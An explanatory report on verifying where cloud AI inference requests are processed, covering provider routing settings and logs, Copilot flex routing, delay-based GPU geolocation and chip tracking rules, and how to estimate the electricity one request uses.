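What CloudTrail records also depends on the endpoint, the address to which the application sends its requests. The details above apply to `bedrock-runtime`. On a newer endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, CloudTrail doesn't log inference unless the customer turns logging on and pays for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. The sample log entry on that page includes `awsRegion` but not `inferenceRegion`. A vendor that switches endpoints to get a new feature could therefore lose its evidence of where requests were processed,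 even if its routing policy stays the same.

AWS can also log the full text of requests and answers. This logging is off by default and doesn't cover the newer endpoint, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The vendor doesn't need these logs to establish where a request was processed, and they would create another copy of the employee's document.

With each answer, Anthropic returns a field, also called `inference_geo`, that indicates where inference ran. In the documented example, its value is "us". That could help an American customer whose contract requires processing to stay in the country, but it doesn't distinguish Oregon from Virginia. Anthropic returns the field to the calling program instead of recording it in an administrator's log, so the vendor has to save it.

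Google Cloud tells customers with location requirements to avoid its global address because they can't control or know which region receives a request, so a vendor using it has no region to record. A respondent in the forum thread knew of no way to determine afterwards which region processed an OpenAI request unless the customer had specified it in advance. This is one person's answer, not a company statement, but it suggests choosing the region before sending anything sensitive. An Azure customer using the EU zone should ask Microsoft whether any log records the region for an individual call, because the call could be processed in any of nine countries.

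Reviewing the log takes little time if the vendor knows what to look for. The vendor should search for inference regions outside the permitted list, identifiers that begin with "global", and calls from unregistered applications. It should also compare the number of log entries with the number of answers its own application delivered. If there are fewer log entries than answers, some traffic might have moved to an endpoint that isn't logging. The vendor should review the settings too, since a provider can change a default or launch a new type of access that the existing policy doesn't cover.

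### Why providers send requests abroad

Cross-border routing lets providers meet uneven demand with fewer accelerators. AWS describes its profiles as a way to absorb unplanned bursts of traffic and says its routing system continuously monitors where models are available. Google Cloud says its global address can reduce the errors customers get when a region runs out of capacity. Google's EU and US addresses let a customer buy one block of reserved capacity for the whole area instead of one for each region.

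The added delay is small. AWS measured typical delays from Zurich of 7 milliseconds to Frankfurt, 10 to Paris and 29 to Spain. Even the delay to Spain adds about 1% to a three-second response.

Customers also pay less if they let the provider choose where to process their requests. Anthropic charges 1.1 times its standard rate for US-only inference, and OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing of eligible models released since 5 March 2026. AWS discounts global routing by about 10%, which makes its geographic option roughly 11% more expensive than the global one. It is unclear from these prices how much of the premium covers extra hardware and how much reflects what regulated customers are willing to pay.

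Some restrictions cost nothing extra. AWS adds no charge for a geographic profile and bases the price on the region where the request starts, so the Frankfurt vendor pays the same even if its request runs in Paris. OpenAI includes residency in ChatGPT Enterprise and its education plan at no extra cost.

Reliability is another reason to use several regions. *HACO* cites damage to submarine cables in the Red Sea and overheating at Azure's West Europe region as recent physical faults that affected cloud services. But global routing doesn't prevent all failures. Microsoft warns that an outage in the primary region of a Global Standard or Data Zone Standard deployment affects all traffic first routed there.

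### Flex routing in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In spring 2026, Microsoft introduced flex routing, a setting that allows it to run the model outside the EU Data Boundary for European Copilot requests during peak demand. Microsoft names the United States, Canada and Australia as the possible destinations. Before flex routing, the boundary was the main location commitment for these customers. According to Lamanna, it is part of the contract for eligible organisations in the EU and EFTA, and they don't have to switch on or buy anything.

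Whether flex routing is on by default depends on the age of the organisation's account and, for older accounts, on which of two notices it received. It is on for accounts created after 25 March 2026. Notice MC1269223, reproduced in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, told older customers that the setting was on and would take effect on 17 April. Notice MC1269219, quoted in schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, told them that the setting was off and that nothing would change unless they enabled it.

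The two notices caused confusion. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* reported that Microsoft had turned flex routing on for all existing customers, which the second notice contradicts. Lobsterpack found that only a handful of EU organisations were seeing the version of the notice with the setting off. In the comments under Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare*, a reader with a Dutch organisation reported receiving that version, while the site's author, also in the EU, could not find it. In its documentation, Microsoft doesn't give older customers a single answer and tells them to check their notices.

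Customers who have bought Microsoft's multi-geo option, which stores data in several countries, don't see the setting. Microsoft doesn't make clear whether that means their requests always stay inside the boundary.

Under flex routing, stored data remains in Europe, except that Microsoft may keep limited pseudonymised data (data with direct identifiers replaced) outside the boundary for security and operational purposes. Microsoft encrypts data in transit and in storage, but TechRadar points out that the data must be readable for the model to process it, so encryption doesn't prevent a computer in Canada from processing the text.

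More than the user's question can leave, because Copilot first searches the organisation's files and messages and adds relevant material to the prompt. Office 365 for IT Pros explains that Copilot sends emails, file contents, metadata and system instructions to the model together. If the Frankfurt employee used Copilot for the summary, a short request could include passages from several internal documents.

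To switch flex routing off, a user with the AI Administrator role opens the Microsoft 365 admin centre, goes to Copilot, then Settings, then "Flexible inferencing during peak load periods", and selects "Do not allow flex routing". The model then runs inside the boundary even at peak times. This setting covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Copilot features in Dynamics 365, Power Platform and Copilot Studio have their own setting in the Power Platform admin centre. It follows the Microsoft 365 setting unless the Power Platform one is stricter, so an administrator who forbids flex routing in Microsoft 365 doesn't need to forbid it again there.

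Microsoft gives capacity as its reason for flex routing. In the notice reproduced in cloudscout.one's *MC1269223*, it presents flex routing as giving customers more flexibility at peak demand, and in its documentation it adds that this helps keep Copilot's performance consistent. Microsoft describes the peaks as typically limited in duration. Office 365 for IT Pros questioned whether Copilot had enough users to exceed European capacity regularly.

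Most of the criticism concerned the default. Office 365 for IT Pros accepted that Microsoft had been open about the change, but objected that customers had little notice and now had to audit every update for legal consequences. Proton, a privacy-focused software company cited by TechRadar, similarly complained that the change shifted the burden of compliance to customers. TechRadar asked Microsoft how the feature affected compliance with the GDPR but did not immediately receive a reply. Lobsterpack gives the example of a five-person accounting firm in Vilnius. A client might ask where the firm's data goes, and nobody there would know that the correct answer had changed on a Friday.

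I find the complaint about the default persuasive. A customer who bought a commitment to process data in Europe had already stated a preference, and leaving the setting off would have respected it. Microsoft's capacity problem may be real, and a customer who values speed over location can reasonably accept processing elsewhere. Two contradictory notices made matters worse because an administrator could read an accurate news report and still be wrong about their own organisation.

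If flex routing was on, that shows only that a request could have left the boundary. Microsoft's instructions explain how to change the setting but don't mention a log of the requests that ran elsewhere. Someone investigating a Copilot request from May 2026 would need to find out what the setting was on that date, then ask Microsoft where the model ran.

The documentation still described these defaults in June 2026, and Microsoft appears to have announced no change since. Lamanna's announcement of Claude's planned move into the boundary doesn't mention flex routing. It is therefore unclear whether an organisation that allows flex routing will be able to keep Claude requests in Europe at peak times, so switching it off is safer.

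### What the commitments leave out

Even a provider that keeps its promise may handle parts of the request elsewhere. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* is unusually explicit that its inference commitment covers work on graphics processors, the chips that run the model. The commitment doesn't cover all the work on ordinary processors, which includes extracting text from an uploaded PDF or Word file. If the Frankfurt employee uploaded the document to ChatGPT, a computer outside Europe might extract its full text before a graphics processor in Europe began the summary.

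The main exclusions are these:

- **Tool calls and connected services.** If the assistant searches the web or opens a file in another company's service, that company's terms apply to the information it receives. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* likewise excludes services such as Slack and Google Drive, although the setting does cover background tasks such as writing conversation titles.
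- **Abuse monitoring.** By default, OpenAI's interface keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, and these may contain prompts and answers. Customers using its European region must have controls that limit this, but OpenAI can withdraw those controls for particular models after notifying the customer in writing.
- **Metadata.** OpenAI's commitments don't cover account details, billing records and usage statistics. They also exclude the schema a programmer supplies to specify the format of an answer, so a programmer shouldn't put confidential information in field names.
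- **Support access.** OpenAI treats support requests as system data, which it may process outside the selected region. An engineer in another country may also be able to reach a machine in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reports that Microsoft is introducing oversight of engineers' access by a partner in the EU.
- **The user's own location.** If the employee opens the summary while travelling in New York, the text leaves Europe without any breach by OpenAI.

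AWS's documents differ on whether it stores prompts and answers. Its guide for Swiss customers says that they exist only in memory in the region that runs the model. Its general documentation says that AWS may store them for abuse detection if the model runs in a region that customers normally have to enable themselves. The vendor should go by the general documentation until AWS confirms in writing what applies to the vendor's account.

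OpenAI excludes ChatGPT features that are still in testing from inference residency. A change to the inference setting applies only to new conversations, so an employee who continues a conversation started before the change may still be using the old setting. ChatGPT Enterprise customers who bought through AWS Marketplace can store their content in Europe but can get inference residency only in the United States.

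The reseller OpenRouter promises to keep prompts and answers in the region "at every step OpenRouter controls", but the model provider's own exclusions still apply. If a reseller joined the Frankfurt chain, the employer would need a commitment from each company that handles the text.

For the summary of 4 December, the employer can obtain the vendor's contractual promise to use EU-only routing and a CloudTrail entry naming Paris. The promise covers several countries. The entry is more specific, but it identifies a group of data centres rather than a building, and it remains the provider's word unless someone can check the location from outside. The employer should record the region as "Paris, recorded by the provider" and mark the street address as missing.

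## Check the location independently

The log entry that places the Frankfurt summary in Paris is still the provider's own record. Someone who can exchange signals with the machine can test that claim without trusting the provider. A delay-based location check times a signal from a landmark, a computer at a known place, to the machine and back. Because signals have a top speed, the round-trip time limits how far the machine can be from the landmark, and a shorter time gives a tighter limit.

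### The distance formula

Light in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of c, its speed in a vacuum, which comes to roughly 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip lasting t, the signal covers at most t · (2/3)c, and the distance between landmark and machine is half of that. The machine is therefore no farther from the landmark than

r = ½ · t · (2/3)c

A round trip of 1 millisecond puts the machine within about 100 km of the computer measuring the delay. Each further millisecond adds about 100 km to that limit, so 10 milliseconds of unexplained delay add about 1,000 km.

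The formula gives the maximum distance, r. Cables rarely run straight, and routers take time to pass signals on, so the machine is usually much closer than r. Because these effects only lengthen the trip, testers can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time. The factor of two thirds applies to ordinary fibre. Radio links carry signals at almost the full speed of light, so a tester who can't rule one out should allow 150 km per millisecond.

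The round-trip time from each landmark sets a circle around it, and the machine must lie inside all of the circles. Suppose the round trip takes 1 millisecond from a landmark in Paris, 5 from London and 7 from Frankfurt. The machine is then within 100 km of Paris, 500 km of London and 700 km of Frankfurt. It cannot be in Zurich, which is well inside the Frankfurt circle but almost 500 km from Paris. When no landmark is very close, the overlap of several medium-sized circles can still be much smaller than any one of them.

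An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the cable allows. A short round trip is therefore good evidence that the machine is nearby, but a long one is compatible with almost any location. To show that a machine is not in Virginia, a tester needs a trustworthy landmark close to where the machine really is.

### The June 2026 experiment on rented GPUs

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried this on rented graphics processors (GPUs). They worked as ordinary customers, who can run programs on the rented machine but have no special access to it.

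The researchers' weakest run tested a machine supposedly in Sofia. They obtained times for 30 of 48 landmarks, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which corresponds to a round trip of about 32 milliseconds. They checked whether Sofia and a set of decoy cities lay inside every circle. Sydney was outside at least one circle by 13,191 km and New York by 3,158 km, but Reykjavik and Sofia were both inside all of them, so the check could not rule out Iceland. It rejected nine of the ten decoys listed in the table, although the text gives the total as 11.

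Alpay and Alpay used other evidence to exclude Reykjavik. The machine's internet address belonged to the Bulgarian telecoms company Vivacom, and in Sofia its traffic entered the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic. This evidence is useful but weaker than a distance limit, because a company can use an address registered in one country on a machine in another.

For a machine with a B200, one of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, Alpay and Alpay reversed the direction and timed signals to it from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published coordinates. The machine didn't answer ordinary pings, so the devices timed connections to one of its open ports. Of the 169 devices that responded, one reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position. Alpay and Alpay looked for the location that fitted the most devices and discarded the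 device with the impossible time. The nearest remaining device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine is within 79 km of it.

They report that the measurements placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. They don't explain how they derived the 44 km from the circles, so the 79 km limit is easier to defend. For a V100, a much older Nvidia chip, measurements from 167 devices placed the machine within 270 km of its declared site and again ruled out 11 decoys. The smallest circle for the V100 had a radius of 298 km because the nearest reliable device was farther away.

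That difference could decide a legal question, because a circle with a 79 km radius around Frankfurt lies entirely inside Germany, while one with a 298 km radius includes parts of France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The Sofia run was also a much easier test than telling Frankfurt from Paris, because most of its decoys were on other continents.

The measurements towards the B200 and V100 have public IDs, so anyone can fetch the data and repeat the calculation. But the experiment covered only a few machines. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can refuse to run the test or stop responding.

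### Tie the timing to a particular chip

A quick reply shows that something nearby answered, but the GPU doing the work may be elsewhere. An operator could have a machine in an approved place answer for a chip in another location. A sound check must establish which chip replied as well as how long the reply took.

The usual way to identify a chip is attestation, part of a set of hardware features called confidential computing that protect data while a chip processes it. Nvidia builds a secret cryptographic key into each of its supported data-centre chips, and the chip signs its statements with that key. The signature doesn't depend on the chip's location, so a chip moved from Frankfurt to Virginia would still produce valid signatures.

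Attestation can provide evidence of a chip's location if a landmark times the chip's reply. The landmark sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it and returns it. Only a device holding the chip's key can produce the right reply, so the delay limits how far away that device can be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100.

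The key is the weak point. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be elsewhere. An operator under suspicion has physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with that access.

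*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure that erases its keys if anyone tries to open it. Tee and Happel try to avoid depending on a stored key by using software to measure the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, which serve as a fingerprint.

In their test, published in May 2026, many parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they succeed. That order varies from chip to chip. The tester supplies a number, called a seed, that changes the conditions of the race. Before a chip is sold, a trusted party would record its fingerprints for many seeds. To check the chip later, that party would send it one of these seeds that hadn't been used in an earlier check, so the operator couldn't replay an old answer.

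Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to match the other two. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

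Tee and Happel's result is more informative than Alpay and Alpay's fingerprint test because Tee and Happel told apart chips that should be identical. Alpay and Alpay measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. They also reached 100%, but on two chips of different models, which already differ in size and memory.

Their sample is still tiny compared with the number of chips a regulator would need to track, and a larger registry would contain more near matches. They also note that nobody has shown that the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, temperature changes and years of use, and that it is unknown whether an attacker could simulate a chip or run the program faster than expected.

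The distance check also works only if the tester can closely predict how long each run takes, which is about 2.9 seconds. A 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that an operator could use inconsistent running times to hide extra distance, but they don't report how much the times varied.

Alpay and Alpay avoid this problem by measuring the fingerprint and the network delay separately, then joining the two records with a hash, a short code that reveals any later change. They argue that this defeats relays because a stand-in machine can't reproduce the original chip's fingerprint. But the measuring devices timed replies from the rented machine's network port, not from the GPU, so the link between chip and location is weaker than in a check where the chip signs the timed reply.

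### Why a customer of a model service can't do the same

The vendor in the Frankfurt case sends text to a model service and gets text back. It doesn't rent a GPU, so it can't run a fingerprint program or request a signature from a particular chip. If it times a simple connection to the service, a front-end server answers first, and that server may be in Frankfurt while the model runs elsewhere. A round trip of 1 millisecond would locate the front end but not the chips behind it.

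The vendor could time the model's answer instead. If the request enters the provider's network in Frankfurt, the formula gives the smallest extra delay for each destination:

| Where the model runs | Straight-line distance from Frankfurt | Smallest extra round trip | Share of a three-second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | about 0 km | about 0 ms | about 0% |
| Paris | about 480 km | 4.8 ms | 0.16% |
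| Northern Virginia | about 6,550 km | 65.5 ms | 2.2% |

Real cables are longer, so the true delays are larger, but response time also varies for many reasons besides distance. The request may wait in a queue or share a batch with longer ones, and the answer may be a few words longer than last time. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds. One extra token adds more time than the minimum difference between Frankfurt and Paris, and four add more than the difference between Frankfurt and Virginia.

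The distance limit still holds, but it becomes useless. If the first word of the summary reaches Frankfurt after half a second, the formula puts the machine within 50,000 km, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Ruling out Virginia would require the first word to arrive within about 65 milliseconds and to come from the model, not from a stored answer on the front end.

Averaging the response times of thousands of identical short requests would help the vendor a little. A persistent gap of 60 milliseconds or more might suggest a transatlantic trip, but busier or slower chips could cause the same gap. The vendor could use requests fixed to the Frankfurt region as a baseline, but it would have to trust the provider about where those ran. Even a convincing average would be evidence only about where requests ran during the test, and the summary of 4 December could have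 run elsewhere.

A vendor that needs an independent check could rent a whole GPU machine in Frankfurt and run an open-weight model on it. It could then time the machine's replies to nearby landmark servers, as Alpay and Alpay did. Alternatively, the provider could attach to each answer a signed statement of which chips produced it, and let outside landmark servers time those chips. None of the large services in Ansari's review offered customers such statements.

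### Location rules and products for AI chips

Governments, by contrast, want location checks to detect smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

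The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that the House version includes the Chip Security Act.

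A senior House Republican released the text of a defense bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days. The bill is not yet law.

The bill doesn't have to lead to delay-based checks. The committee's March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The department would choose the mechanism, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the choices as facility inspections, statements by companies, or signals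 from the chips.

Such a law would help only indirectly with the Frankfurt request. It could give the US government evidence that chips exported to France were still in France. It would not cover chips in Virginia, because nobody has exported them, and the employer could not use it to find out which chips handled its document.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, already lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The tool was originally optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it a requirement for emerging cloud companies outside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs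 and combines data reported by the servers with communication delays.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to identify a metropolitan area, and usually a country, but not a building.

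Published cost estimates are low but inconsistent. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, developed the delay-based proposal for AI chips in 2024. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software solution would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper IAPS first published, estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, the highest annual figure would be $125 per chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

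### The case for location checks, and the objections

Supporters argue that location checks would be useful even if smugglers could sometimes evade them. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that the export-control office has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. A check that flags missing chips would help investigators decide where to look and force smugglers to spend money avoiding it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in a 2025 report that software checks would also let honest owners prove their chips were not in China.

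Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a timed reply reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing. Satellite positioning is a poor substitute because its signals don't penetrate data-centre walls well and are easy to fake.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it. According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia now requires some customers to run a similar tool, so infeasibility is no longer a persuasive objection to a basic check, though a determined smuggler might still be able to defeat one.

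The sceptics have the better evidence on that point. CSET supports using the checks to generate leads but says that their serious shortcomings have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald list several. An operator can add delay or use faster links, and an attacker who controls a landmark can falsify the times. The method also can't locate a chip in a crate, because a chip needs power and a network connection to reply. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

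Other objections concern trust. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the bill's text may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the fear of remote shutdown, but foreign buyers may still dislike hardware that reports its location to an American company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology, and whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions. Beijing objected in July 2026 to adding the chip measures to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

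In Nvidia's system, Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the landmark servers that time them. CSET recommends that a certified third party run such servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The same reasoning applies to a cloud company's claims about its regions, because landmarks it controlled would add little evidence beyond its own logs.

### Audits and site inspections

An inspector can do what a timing signal can't, which is to look at the machines. Avellar and Grunewald compare inspection with several remote methods, and Tavenner's interview with one of CSET's authors gives a second opinion on the same options:

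| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | CSET's view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | High | Meets its criteria | Added delay, relays, chips that are switched off |
| On-site inspection | High | Meets its criteria | Cost, staged equipment |
| Video inspection | Medium | Not secure enough | Faked or staged video |
| Sending chips in for inspection | High | Not secure enough | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |

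Under CSET's four criteria, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET also simulated the cost and results of delay-based checks and physical inspections in more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. CSET still recommends inspections for following up leads, because delay-based checks can't show why a reply is late or missing.

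Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company submit its inventory and rack plan before an on-site inspection. Inspectors would then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records and photograph the equipment. Fake equipment could defeat this check. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle chips to China and staged replica servers for inspectors, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work and to verify the identity of the people showing them round. A cryptographic signature from a running chip would be stronger evidence.

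Location checks also work better when the operator can't predict them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act might be predictable enough for an operator to move equipment beforehand. Video walkthroughs can be arranged more quickly, and an auditor can make them harder to fake by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Another option is to require an owner to deliver a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to cause little disruption, since operators in one study of 1,056 GPUs already replaced about 0.45% of them each year.

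Inspections of declared sites can also miss undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

All these audits are designed to find out whether a chip has left its approved destination. The employer in Frankfurt needs to know which data centre processed its request, which is harder to establish because the provider can send the request to the wrong one even when the chips in Paris and Virginia are where they should be. An inspector who counted every GPU in Paris would confirm that the data centre exists and could have done the work, but not that it processed the summary.

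To test the log, an auditor would have to choose entries at random and trace each one through the provider's internal scheduling records to specific machines. The auditor could then locate those machines by inspection or timing, and could also send test requests during the visit and watch where they ran. Few individual customers could demand this, but one auditor could do it for all of a provider's customers and publish how many entries were correct.

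The employer has no such audit or chip signature for the summary of 4 December, so it should keep the entry "Paris, recorded by the provider" and mark the independent check as missing. The grid serving Paris is also the best available answer for where the electricity came from.

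## Estimate how much electricity the request used

The log entry for the Frankfurt summary records the time and region but not the energy used. None of the companies in the chain gives the employer a meter reading for the request, so the employer has to estimate. The result depends on which equipment the employer includes and how it divides the energy among users who shared the same chips. The usual unit is the watt-hour (Wh), the energy a 100-watt television uses in 36 seconds.

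### What to count

Answering a request uses electricity in four places: the accelerator chips, their host computers, spare machines, and the equipment for cooling and power conversion. Each host computer's processor and memory keep a group of accelerators supplied with work. The operator keeps the spare machines switched on for bursts of traffic and breakdowns, so they draw power even while idle.

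Elsworth and colleagues measured all four for Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025:

| Part | Energy for the median text prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | |

The overhead normally enters the sum through power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use:

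electricity = (accelerators + hosts + idle reserve) × PUE

With Google's average PUE of 1.09, this gives (0.14 + 0.06 + 0.02) × 1.09 = 0.24 Wh. PUE varies considerably between buildings. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) cites company-wide values of 1.14 for Amazon and 1.17 for Microsoft, and an industry survey average of 1.56. At 1.56, the same computing would need 0.34 Wh.

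Many published figures cover only the accelerators. To show the effect, Elsworth and colleagues repeated their calculation for the accelerators alone, using only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, and got 0.10 Wh, less than half the full figure.

Elsworth and colleagues' full figure still excludes training, as well as the public internet and the user's device, which Google doesn't control. They also treat the network inside the data centre as negligible. In the Frankfurt case, the same boundary would leave out the employee's laptop and the vendor's own application server.

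Test conditions affect the estimate as much as the measurement boundary does. Two benchmark projects measured the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, and their results differed by a factor of six. One project ran requests one at a time, while the other ran them in batches, as a commercial service would.

### Why one request has no meter of its own

A power sensor reads a whole chip or machine, which may be working on many customers' requests at once. Processing requests together saves a lot of energy. In *JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), small language models ran on groups of eight requests. Processing each group as one batch used 0.55 Wh on average, against 2.37 Wh for the same requests one at a time. Because the saving comes from running the requests together, no measurement can show how much of it belongs to each user, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing it.

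In the following invented example, a batch of three requests uses 0.60 Wh. The Frankfurt summary involves a long document and a short answer.

| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Processing time | Energy by tokens written | Energy by processing time | Energy by all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt summary | 3,800 | 200 | 4 s | 0.12 Wh | 0.20 Wh | 0.48 Wh |
| Long essay | 100 | 600 | 6 s | 0.36 Wh | 0.30 Wh | 0.08 Wh |
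| Short answer | 100 | 200 | 2 s | 0.12 Wh | 0.10 Wh | 0.04 Wh |

The summary accounts for 200 of the 1,000 tokens written, so the first rule assigns it a fifth of the energy, or 0.12 Wh. It accounts for 4 of the 12 seconds of processing time, so the second rule assigns it a third, or 0.20 Wh. If tokens read count the same as tokens written, its share rises to 0.48 Wh, even though the machines did the same work in each case.

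Researchers also use other rules. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) divides a batch's energy equally among its requests. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) divides each moment's energy among the requests still running at that moment. If the three requests above started together and the power stayed constant, this rule would give the summary 0.17 Wh.

Energy per token can also be a misleading measure. Every request uses a fixed amount of energy to start up and read the prompt, plus more for each token written. A longer answer spreads the fixed amount over more tokens, so energy per token can fall while energy per request rises. A provider could therefore accurately report an improvement per token even though its customers' requests were using more electricity.

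Luo and colleagues tested the all-tokens rule against the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing joint costs. The Shapley value charges each request the energy it adds to the batch, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined:

charge for request i = average of [E(S with i) − E(S)]

Here S is the set of requests already in the batch, and E is the energy needed to process a set. Suppose request A uses 0.30 Wh alone, request B uses 0.20 Wh alone, and the two use 0.40 Wh together. A adds 0.30 Wh if it joins first and 0.20 Wh if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.25 Wh. B's share is 0.15 Wh, and the two shares add up to the measured total.

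Calculating this for eight requests required running and measuring all 255 possible combinations. Compared with the Shapley values, the all-tokens rule assigned about a quarter of each batch's energy to the wrong requests. In the worst case, it assigned 0.70 Wh to an 8,254-token prompt whose Shapley value was 0.27 Wh. Reading a token usually takes much less energy than writing one, so the 0.48 Wh in the table is probably too high as well.

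The researchers also trained a simple formula that predicts a request's share of a batch's energy use from the numbers of tokens read and written. It reduced the average error by about 60% when requests arrived at different times, as they do in a live service. A provider could run the formula with very little computation, but a customer couldn't use it because it also requires the whole batch's energy use and the token counts of the other users' requests.

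These experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single chip and counted only the energy above the chip's idle level. The error may differ for a model spread over dozens of chips. The Shapley value is also a convention about fairness, though a well-reasoned one, so an energy figure for a single request should always be reported with the rule used to calculate it.

### Google's measurement of August 2025

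Google divided each model's total energy by its number of prompts, so it didn't have to split the energy of individual batches. Sensors at the machines' power supplies measured the power. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton stresses that Google metered this energy in production instead of estimating it, which is the main strength of Google's study. Outsiders can measure open-weight models on rented machines, but they can't see how busy a commercial service keeps its chips or how much spare capacity it holds.

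The 0.24 Wh figure is a median, so it doesn't reflect how much electricity the most energy-intensive prompts use. If six of every ten prompts go to a model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and four go to a model that uses 2 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh but the mean is 0.92 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then miss more than three quarters of the electricity.

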